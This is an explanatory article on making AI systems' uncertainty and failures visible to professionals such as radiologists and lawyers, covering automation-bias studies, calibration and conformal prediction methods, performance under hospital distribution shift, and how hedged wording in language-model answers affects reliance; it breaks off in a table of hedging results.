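# Transparency of AI systems to professional users: showing uncertainty and failure to the people who act on the output

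## What professionals need to know about a model's output

Transparency to professional users means giving people who act on an AI system's output at work the information they need to judge that output. These users include radiologists who read scans with AI marks on them, lawyers who file briefs that a language model helped to draft, and officials who decide benefit claims with a risk score on the screen. They are responsible for the result. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the hospital, law firm or agency that uses it. A wrong output often looks just like a right one, so much of the research concerns failure signals, which are any signs, from the system or about it, that an output may be wrong or that the system is not working as intended.

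In a British experiment, ten professional mammogram readers examined a woman's breast X-rays, on which a commercial AI tool had outlined three regions. The tool gave two regions a suspicion score of 35% and the third a score of 10%. The readers had to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Three years of follow-up confirmed that she was healthy. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report from July 2026, six of the ten had marked something suspicious on the same images without AI, but only two did so with the outlines on the screen. The readers' decisions were better with the AI even though all three of its marks were false, perhaps because they took 35% for a low score. Whether it is low depends on how often regions with that score turn out to be cancer, which readers can't tell from an outline and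 a score alone.

### Four kinds of information

General performance is the system's record over many cases: how many cancers it catches, how many healthy women it flags, and whether those rates hold for this clinic's patients. A deployer needs these figures before buying the system, and a reader needs them to judge reasonably how much to rely on it at first. The figures don't help the reader identify which of today's marks are wrong.

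A radiologist reading a mammogram needs to know how reliable the AI's output is on the case at hand. The suspicion score rates how suspicious the breast looks, but not how reliable that rating is, and a score of 10% can rest on thousands of similar images or on none. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, complained in December 2026 that standard mammography tools supply the score and nothing about its reliability. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an alternative that Bahl and colleagues tested. It sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, for which radiologists are advised to rely on their own assessment. Readers caught 95% of cancers with it (the article's summary gives 93%), against 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% unaided. Specificity, the share of healthy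 cases that readers rightly clear, did not differ significantly. The test set must have contained a much higher share of cancers than a normal clinic sees, because about a third of the cases that unaided readers cleared were cancers. Bahl asked for larger studies.

Professionals also need to know the reasons for an output. An outline on a mammogram gives a crude reason by showing where the tool found something. Other systems list the factors that raised a risk score, or cite the passage behind a legal answer. Reasons direct the professional's attention, but a wrong output can also come with a clear reason. Whether explanations help people catch errors has to be tested by experiment.

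Finally, the user needs to know whether the system is working normally now. Last year's accuracy figures will not show that a hospital replaced its scanner last week or that a data feed broke overnight. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people use automated machinery, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

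Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into purpose, process and performance. Process and performance roughly match reasons and general performance. It also helps professionals to know the system's purpose, meaning what its designers built it to do, because a performance record holds only for the use in which it was measured. Good results in routine screening are weak evidence of how well a system works for women who arrive with a lump.

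### Transparent to whom

The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts, which regulate medical devices, jointly define the transparency of a device that uses machine learning as the degree to which appropriate information about it reaches the relevant audiences clearly. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic, by which the regulators mean how the device reached a result.

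The audiences want different things. Developers need training data, error logs and access to the model's internals, because their job is to fix it. A regulator needs test results and documentation to decide whether the product may stay on the market. The patient, or the person refused a benefit, has an interest in knowing that a machine took part and how to contest the decision. A professional user cannot repair the model and often has only minutes for a case, so the useful information is whatever bears on accepting or overriding this output. A provider can satisfy a regulator with a thick technical file and still leave the radiologist with a bare number. (What the law obliges providers and deployers to disclose, and to whom, is a separate matter.)

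The American standards agency, NIST (2021), distinguished "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" in a draft taxonomy, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Under that taxonomy, a system is transparent if its output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainable if people can easily understand how the model operates, and interpretable if they can use the output to make a meaningful decision. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the agency is now revising, also lists "accountable and transparent" separately from "explainable and interpretable". Many machine-learning researchers, however, use "interpretability" to mean the study of a model's inner workings.

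The mammogram example shows why transparency, explanation and interpretability need to be distinguished. Publishing the tool's error rates would make it more transparent without explaining the score. Identifying which pixels raised the score would explain it, but might still leave the person reading the mammogram unsure what to do. Interpretability, in NIST's 2021 sense, concerns what the 35% means. If it means that 35 in 100 such regions are cancer, the person reading the mammogram can weigh it. A score is calibrated when the stated confidence matches the actual frequency in this way, and a score from 0 to 100 is not automatically calibrated.

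### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior that follows. The two often go together, but an operator may trust a machine and not have time to engage it, and a doctor at the end of a shift may doubt a tool but follow it anyway because checking takes ten minutes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise treat reliance as an action that trust, time savings and reduced workload can all influence.

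Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had invented. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output. Lee and See give the example of some paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and overriding wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure reliance and favours a stricter definition, which requires the person to be able to tell correct advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will mostly be right without showing that ability.

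One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and stop looking for contrary evidence, even when the output is wrong. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction or alert.

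Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found the omission error in the mammography experiment described above. Their ten readers, from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool had falsely marked, specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, so readers did not simply obey the tool. The drop in sensitivity is large for such experienced readers, even though the researchers deliberately included many AI errors and the AI round always came second.

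It is also easy to induce commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Nobody read the cases without suggestions, so the gap reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

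Experience may protect better against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. An expert can inspect a false mark and dismiss it, but nothing prompts a second look when the tool marks nothing. These are small studies of different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

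### Four outcomes in 100 cases

Suppose a system answers yes or no on 100 cases and gets 80 right. The user accepts or overrides each answer, with these results:

| | AI output right (80 cases) | AI output wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts (84 cases) | 70 right decisions | 14 wrong decisions: over-reliance |
| User overrides (16 cases) | 10 wrong decisions: under-reliance | 6 right decisions |

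The user made 70 + 6 = 76 right decisions, fewer than the 80 the system would have made alone. The user corrected six wrong outputs but overrode ten right ones, so 6 of the 16 overrides were sound. In general, if the system is right in *A* cases, and the user needlessly overrides *U* of those and corrects *C* of the wrong ones, the number of right decisions is *A* − *U* + *C*. Checking improves on the system alone only when *C* is larger than *U*, which means more than half of the overrides are sound.

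Suppose the provider redesigns the screen, users report that they trust the system more, and acceptances rise from 84 to 90. If the six extra acceptances are all correct outputs that users previously overrode, the tally rises to 82. If they are all wrong outputs that users previously caught, it falls to 70. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, and the trust scores could be too, so higher reported trust does not measure success.

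Raees and Papangelis make the same complaint about the research. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. The table above also doesn't show whether a user who accepts an output had reached the same answer alone. Many experimenters therefore record the user's judgement both before and after showing the AI's advice.

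Suppose the user's first judgement was right in 70 of the 100 cases. Among the 20 wrong outputs, the user began with the right answer in 12, keeping it in 6 and giving it up in 6. In the other 8, user and system made the same mistake independently. So the user gave up a right answer because of the AI in only 6 of the 14 cases that count as over-reliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the user keeps when the advice is wrong, here 6 of 12. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the user changes when the advice is right. If the user began wrong on 22 of the 80 right outputs and switched on 12, that share is 55%. On these numbers, the AI helped the user go from 70 right answers to 76. Whether that counts as success depends on the alternative. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge will compare 76 with 70, while one that could let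 the system run alone will compare it with the 80 the system gets right.

This research is limited because participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people, often crowd workers with little at stake. Its measures also depend on each output being simply right or wrong, but a language model's draft contract may have nine sound clauses and one dangerous one.

A user who knows only that the system is right 80% of the time, and who is right less often alone, can do no better than accept every output. To exceed 80%, the user needs some way to tell wrong outputs from right ones, either a signal about the particular case or their own skill.

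Automation tends to erode that skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. Those interventions are rare and difficult, and the operator is out of practice when they come. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Watching is also hard, since even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The paper recommends, among other things, that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The mammography tool in the British experiment did not fail obviously, because when it missed a cancer, the readers saw an image without a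 mark on the tumour, much as they would have seen a healthy one.

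## How predictive models estimate their own uncertainty

To fail obviously, as Bainbridge recommended, a system needs some measure of its own uncertainty. Most classifiers, the models that sort cases into categories, already compute a score that resembles one, but a doctor or an engineer cannot yet read that score as a probability. Converting it into one takes several steps, and the result is reliable only for cases like those on which the developer checked it.

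### From raw scores to percentages

Suppose a model sorts photographs of skin lesions into moles, melanomas and keratoses (harmless scaly growths). For one photograph, the model's last layer produces the raw scores 4, 2 and 1. The softmax function turns these scores into percentages by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total, here 64.7.

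| | Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score *z* | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| *e* to the power *z* | 54.6 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Softmax output | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

The model's answer is "mole", with a confidence score of 84.4%. Nothing in this arithmetic ties the figure to how often such answers are right. Softmax divides 100% among the three categories whatever the picture shows, so a photograph of a carpet would also get percentages for mole, melanoma and keratosis. The result also depends on the scale of the raw scores. If all three were twice as large, their order would be the same but the confidence would be 98%. (A language model computes a softmax for each fragment of text it writes, which does not directly give the chance that the whole answer is true.)

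Training tends to inflate a network's raw scores, which makes it overconfident. The usual procedure penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. Once the network classifies nearly every training case correctly, the penalty can fall further only if the probabilities move closer to 100%, which takes larger raw scores. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that deeper and wider networks made fewer errors but were more overconfident. Late in the training of one 110-layer image classifier, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities became less reliable. The paper does not claim to prove the cause. Its figures come from the networks of 2017, so they are a poor guide to how overconfident any current product is.

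### Measuring calibration

A confidence score is perfectly calibrated if, for every level *p* between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Many medical models instead predict the risk of an event, such as death within 30 days. Such a model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens, rather than how often the model is right. For example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% would die within 30 days.

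Nobody can check this at every level with a finite number of cases, so evaluators group cases with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented test on 100 cases:

| Confidence | Cases | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 11 points |

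The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − confidence|

In the table it comes to 0.20 × 5 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.50 × 11 = 9.5 percentage points. The value depends partly on how the evaluator chooses the groups, so published figures are comparable only if the grouping is the same.

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all cases, where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can be calculated without sorting the cases into groups. Lower scores are better. An answer with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The Brier score for the table is 0.189.

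The ECE and the Brier score can move in opposite directions. Since 74 of the 100 answers are right, the developer could replace every confidence score with 74%. The ECE would fall to zero, but every case would have the same score, and the Brier score would rise slightly to 0.192. If the developer instead replaced 60%, 80% and 95% with the observed 55%, 70% and 84%, the ECE would also be zero, but the Brier score would improve to 0.180. Scores that barely differ between cases also occur in practice. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reports that a model can be reasonably calibrated on average and still have little clinical value because its predicted risks all lie in a narrow range. Calibration is therefore not enough for good decisions, which also depend on discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate right answers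 from wrong ones.

Medical papers often report a calibration slope and intercept. Evaluators get them by fitting a line between predicted and actual risk, both expressed as the logarithm of the odds. The ideal slope is 1 and the ideal intercept is 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. A positive intercept means the model understates the risk overall.

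### Rescaling the scores

A developer can often repair calibration without retraining the model. The standard methods need held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used in training.

Platt scaling is for models with two possible outcomes. It takes the raw score *z* and computes a new probability

*q* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*az* + *b*))

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to fit the held-out outcomes as closely as possible. Changing *b* moves all the risks up or down, and changing *a* spreads them out or brings them closer together.

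Temperature scaling is a simpler, related method that also works for many categories. It divides every raw score by a single number *T* before the softmax. With *T* = 2, the lesion's scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the percentages become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. The model still answers "mole", but with much less confidence. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories.

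In a two-outcome model, neither method changes the order of patients by predicted risk, provided *a* is positive, so a triage list sorted by risk stays the same. The AUROC, or C-statistic, also stays the same. This standard measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Rescaling could therefore make a 35% score for a region on a mammogram mean that 35 in 100 such regions are cancer, but it could not make the tool any better at telling which ones are. With three or more categories, temperature scaling never changes the model's answer, but it can reverse the order of two cases whose confidence scores are close.

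More flexible methods than Platt scaling need more data. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a step function that never decreases instead of a smooth curve. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) compares the two methods on a dementia model whose calibration slope had risen to 2.06 among patients from a later period. After Platt scaling, the slope was statistically compatible with 1. Isotonic regression, fitted to only 205 patients, overcorrected the slope to 0.14.

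### Two kinds of doubt

A model can be well calibrated and still predict a 50% risk of death for different reasons. Half of all patients with these blood values may die, and the model may have learned this accurately from thousands of records, or the training data may have contained only three such patients. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the doubt that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities given the inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and it should shrink with more training data. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only while the inputs stay the same, since another blood test might distinguish the patients who will die from those who won't. High aleatoric uncertainty would therefore be a reason for a doctor to order another test, and high epistemic uncertainty a reason to set the model's output aside.

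Developers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by producing several predictions for the same case and measuring how much they differ. The predictions can come from an ensemble, which is a group of models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. Suppose five networks give one patient risks of 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%, and another patient risks of 5%, 20%, 40%, 90% and 95%. Both averages are 50%, but the networks disagree much more about the second patient.

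A common formula measures these uncertainties with entropy, which ranges from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for an even chance. The entropy of the average prediction counts as total uncertainty, the average of the five networks' entropies counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference counts as epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic uncertainty is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 bits for the patient on whom the networks disagree, and almost zero for the other patient.

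Training five large networks takes a lot of computation. *Position Paper* (Fan, 2025) describes a substitute, Monte Carlo dropout, that requires training only one. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. If the developer leaves it on after training and runs the same case many times, each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. The repeated runs make each case take longer.

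Fan argues that medical AI should distinguish the sources of doubt, because a surgeon may want to know whether the model lacked data on similar patients (epistemic uncertainty) or the scan was poor (aleatoric uncertainty). Researchers disagree about whether current methods can separate the two. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reviews evidence that estimates of the two are often almost perfectly correlated. In work it cites, aleatoric estimates were about as good as epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar inputs, a task that should suit epistemic estimates better. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither of the two separation methods it tested worked, including an information-theoretic one like the entropy formula above.

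An ensemble's members usually share their training data. If that data contains no examples of a rare disease, all the members may give the same wrong answer with high confidence, and the formula will show no epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) argues more generally that many methods capture only the variation due to the training procedure and miss the variation that different training data would have caused. It also shows that when a model is too simple for its task, the resulting error inflates the aleatoric estimate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more concepts than two words can cover.

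*Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) offers a more practical test, which is to collect more data where the model's uncertainty is high, retrain it, and see where the uncertainty disappears. The uncertainty that disappears was epistemic. This may be the most convincing way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but it is a tool for developers and cannot help a doctor with the current patient. For now, showing users a separate figure for each would overstate how well the methods can separate them. Even an accurate aleatoric figure reflects only the information given to the model, and a doctor who has talked to the patient may have reason to be more certain than the figure suggests.

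### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of attaching a number to one answer, it produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. For a 10% error target and 499 held-out cases, the simplest version works like this:

1. For each held-out case, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The result is high when the model did badly.
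2. Sort the 499 results from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 450th as the cut-off. The position comes from (499 + 1) × 0.9 = 450, rounded up when it is not a whole number.
4. For a new case, compute 1 minus the probability of each possible answer, and put every answer at or below the cut-off in the set.

Suppose the 450th value is 0.80. Every answer with a probability of at least 20% then goes into the set. The lesion with 84.4% for mole gets a set with one answer. Another lesion, with 55% for mole, 30% for melanoma and 15% for keratosis, gets the set "mole or melanoma". With a lower cut-off, some sets can be empty, and the deployer needs a rule for those. (How professionals react to such sets is a matter for experiments on display.)

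The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 499, its own result is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined order. The chance that it lands among the lowest 450 is 450 in 500, or 90%. Formally,

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error target, here 0.1. The model doesn't have to be good, since a poor model merely gets larger sets. The condition is exchangeability, which means that the held-out cases and the new case could have arrived in any order with equal probability.

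The 90% guarantee is an average over possible new cases and possible batches of held-out cases. With one batch of 499, the long-run figure will usually lie between about 87% and 93%. The guarantee does not apply to each patient or each group of patients, so a doctor who gets a set with one answer cannot conclude that this answer has a 90% chance of being right.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction sets for whether a patient will die in hospital, using intensive care records from 82 American hospitals. The sets were meant to contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. For one model, they did so for 89.5% of patients overall but only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a method can miss most of the deaths and still come close to its target. Setting separate cut-offs by predicted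 risk and outcome raised coverage of the deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then got the set "survives or dies", which gives the doctor no information.

The same averaging can hide differences between hospitals. If the sets contain the truth too rarely at one hospital and more often than necessary at another, the combined figure can still be 90%. To know whether the 90% holds for its own patients, a hospital has to test the sets on them.

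### What happens at a new hospital

Calibration can fail even when a model ranks patients as well as before. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model that moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to one where 20% do. The odds of sepsis rise from one septic patient for every nine without sepsis to one for every four, a factor of 2.25. If septic patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do patients without sepsis, each patient's odds rise by the same factor. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% then has a real risk of about 49%, although the model still ranks patients in the same order.

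A model that predicts long hospital stays after repair of the aorta underestimated the risk at a second hospital but still ranked patients well. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* reports a calibration intercept of 0.005 where the model was developed and 1.633 at the second hospital, where the actual odds of a long stay were roughly five times the predicted odds. The calibration slope, 0.859, did not differ significantly from 1. Other models make predictions that are too extreme when used at new hospitals. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts long intensive care stays after heart surgery. Its slope was 0.973 where it was developed and 0.634 on patients from other hospitals. It also ranked those patients less well, with an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.77, which rescaling the predictions could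 not have repaired.

A model's predictions can be close to correct on average but far too high for the patients it rates as most at risk. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day mortality prediction*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) trained a model at a Boston hospital and tested it on intensive care patients at Stanford, in Bern and in a database of 208 American hospitals. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.6 percentage points in Boston and between 1.8 and 3.6 elsewhere. At Stanford, the average predicted risk of death was 1.6 points too high, but it was 16.7 points too high among the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, who would be the first to trigger an alert. The Stanford database has no times of death, so the researchers had to estimate who died within 30 days. Temperature scaling with the value fitted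 in Boston improved calibration in Bern, barely changed it at Stanford and made it worse in the 208 hospitals.

The same risk score can mean different things at different hospitals, even after each has tuned the model locally. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied a sepsis score from 0 to 100 that the software company Epic supplies to hundreds of American hospitals. Each of the four health systems studied had tuned the model on its own past patients. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system, 29 at another, and 35 and 37 at the other two. A score of 30 was therefore above the threshold at two systems and below it at the others, so a doctor who moved from one system to another would have to relearn the scale.

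Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new patients come from a different source than the held-out cases. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, moved a model from images taken mostly with a dermatoscope, a skin microscope, to smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every category equal weight, fell from 74% to 55%, its calibration worsened and its prediction sets became less informative. The drop in coverage varies widely. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a 2026 study of pancreatic cancer, four conformal methods had a coverage target of 95% but reached only 78% to 85% on a new group of patients. One of them included a correction for the change in patients, which made no difference.

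*The dashboard says "perfect"* reports a much larger failure outside medicine. Prediction sets for detecting computer intrusions were meant to contain the correct answer in 90% of cases, but did so in only 15% to 38% when tested on another year's data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports similarly low coverage, 21% to 25%, for a kidney-disease model. That test included only 100 patients and lacked 7 of the model's 24 inputs, so it shows that coverage can fall this low but is weak evidence of how often this happens.

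Conformal prediction sets can remain useful when their coverage guarantee no longer holds. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* reports that a classifier made 129 errors in 789 cases on lymphoma samples that differed measurably from the training data, and that the conformal method marked 112 of those errors as uncertain. How useful this is to a clinic also depends on how many correct predictions the method marks as uncertain.

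The obvious remedy is to recalibrate on local patients, but this can make the model's answers less specific. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* describes a model that outputs a set of possible diagnoses for each eye scan. At one new site, the set contained the right diagnosis in 75% of cases. Recalibrating with a tenth of that site's labelled scans raised this to 95%, but the share of sets with only one diagnosis fell from 95% to 21%. The original sets had implied far more certainty than the model's accuracy at that site justified.

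Hospitals also need to know when a model is poorly calibrated. Of 45 studies of models that predict sepsis after surgery, only nine reported an explicit calibration analysis, according to the 2026 review *Before Sepsis Strikes*. Small hospitals may also have too few patients to recalibrate a model. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examined a readmission score at a large hospital in Tennessee and two smaller ones in the same network. Under statistical guidelines, recalibrating the score required 16,461 cases at one of the small hospitals and 15,299 at the other, but they had only 3,187 and 905. Reusing the same records until they reached the required number worked at the larger of the two but not at the smaller. Combining the data of all three hospitals made little difference, because the large hospital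 supplied between 88% and 97% of the cases.

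## How language models and agents signal doubt and failure

The calibration methods for medical risk models assume a fixed list of outcomes, such as sepsis or no sepsis, but a language model has no such list. If a lawyer asks whether a client can still sue over a broken contract, the model may write three paragraphs with a deadline, two exceptions and a court case. Professionals also delegate work to agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands, opening files and using other software. An agent may work for hours and then hand over a one-page summary.

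### Why free text has no single confidence score

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text, but this number is a poor guide to whether the text is true. It falls as the text gets longer, so if each of 200 tokens has a probability of 99%, the whole answer has a probability of about 13%, even if every statement in it is correct. It also depends on wording, because the model divides probability among all the ways of saying the same thing, such as "the deadline is six years" and "you have six years to sue".

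A single score for three paragraphs would also be ambiguous. A score of 80% could be the chance that the whole answer is right or the share of its statements that are right, and the lawyer would not learn from either whether the court case exists. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the expected calibration error (ECE) and similar measures, which come from work on classifiers, are increasingly insufficient for models that write and act. An agent repeatedly has to choose whether to go ahead, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help, and overconfidence can lead to the wrong choice at any step.

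### Where a confidence score can come from

Developers can estimate a model's confidence in a short answer or a single claim. Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model produces them anyway, although not every provider gives customers access to them. Since these probabilities also depend on how an answer is worded, a developer can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the estimate. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method, used with a small version of GPT-4o on trivia questions, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

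A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. This takes at most one extra query and needs no access to the model's internals. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities in a task where a person describes a puzzle piece and a model picks it from 24 similar ones. The token probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of the picks were right. When the researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the ECE was 15 percentage points, compared with 44 for the token probabilities. The AUROC was still only 0.65. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, stated doubt rose when the person's instructions were vaguer. It barely changed when easily confused pieces were present, although these raised the error rate from 19% to 50%.

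Sampling methods put the same question to the model several times and measure how much the answers differ. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first, so that differences in wording don't count as doubt. If seven of ten answers give a deadline of six years, two give three years and one gives twelve, the entropy is 1.16 bits, compared with zero if all ten agreed. The developer has to generate ten answers instead of one and compare their meanings. As with an ensemble whose members share their training data, the method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

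A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. The developer trains it on answers already marked right or wrong. Running it adds little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model normally lack. It may also fail on questions unlike its training examples.

None of these methods separates right from wrong answers very well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results across methods and models and puts most AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It also estimates how many right answers a developer would lose by withholding the least confident answers. If a model gets 75 of 100 answers right, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% this way would mean discarding more than half of the right answers,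 leaving at most 37 right ones and about two wrong ones. Better calibration would not help, because the problem is how poorly the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

### How people read hedged and confident wording

Users of a chat assistant usually see no confidence score and have to judge an answer's reliability from the text. Steyvers and colleagues compared such judgments with the models' own confidence scores. They showed 301 lay participants in the United States a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' scores had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

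In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations, from a bare statement of about nine words to texts with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Participants were more confident in the longer texts but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for long texts and 0.57 for bare statements). A lawyer who finds a detailed memo more convincing than a one-line answer may therefore be responding to its length.

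The researchers also varied the wording between "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure", then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence score. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, but their own answers did not improve. Participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Professionals might gain more from the same signal because they can look the matter up or work it out, but this experiment did not include any.

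Small differences in phrasing can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". A provider that treats "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" as synonyms would be sending users two different signals.

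Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges reduce over-reliance. They asked 404 lay participants, recruited on a crowdsourcing site, eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. Participants could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right for four questions and wrong for four. For one of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table shows the share of questions participants answered correctly, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

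| What participants saw | All questions | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

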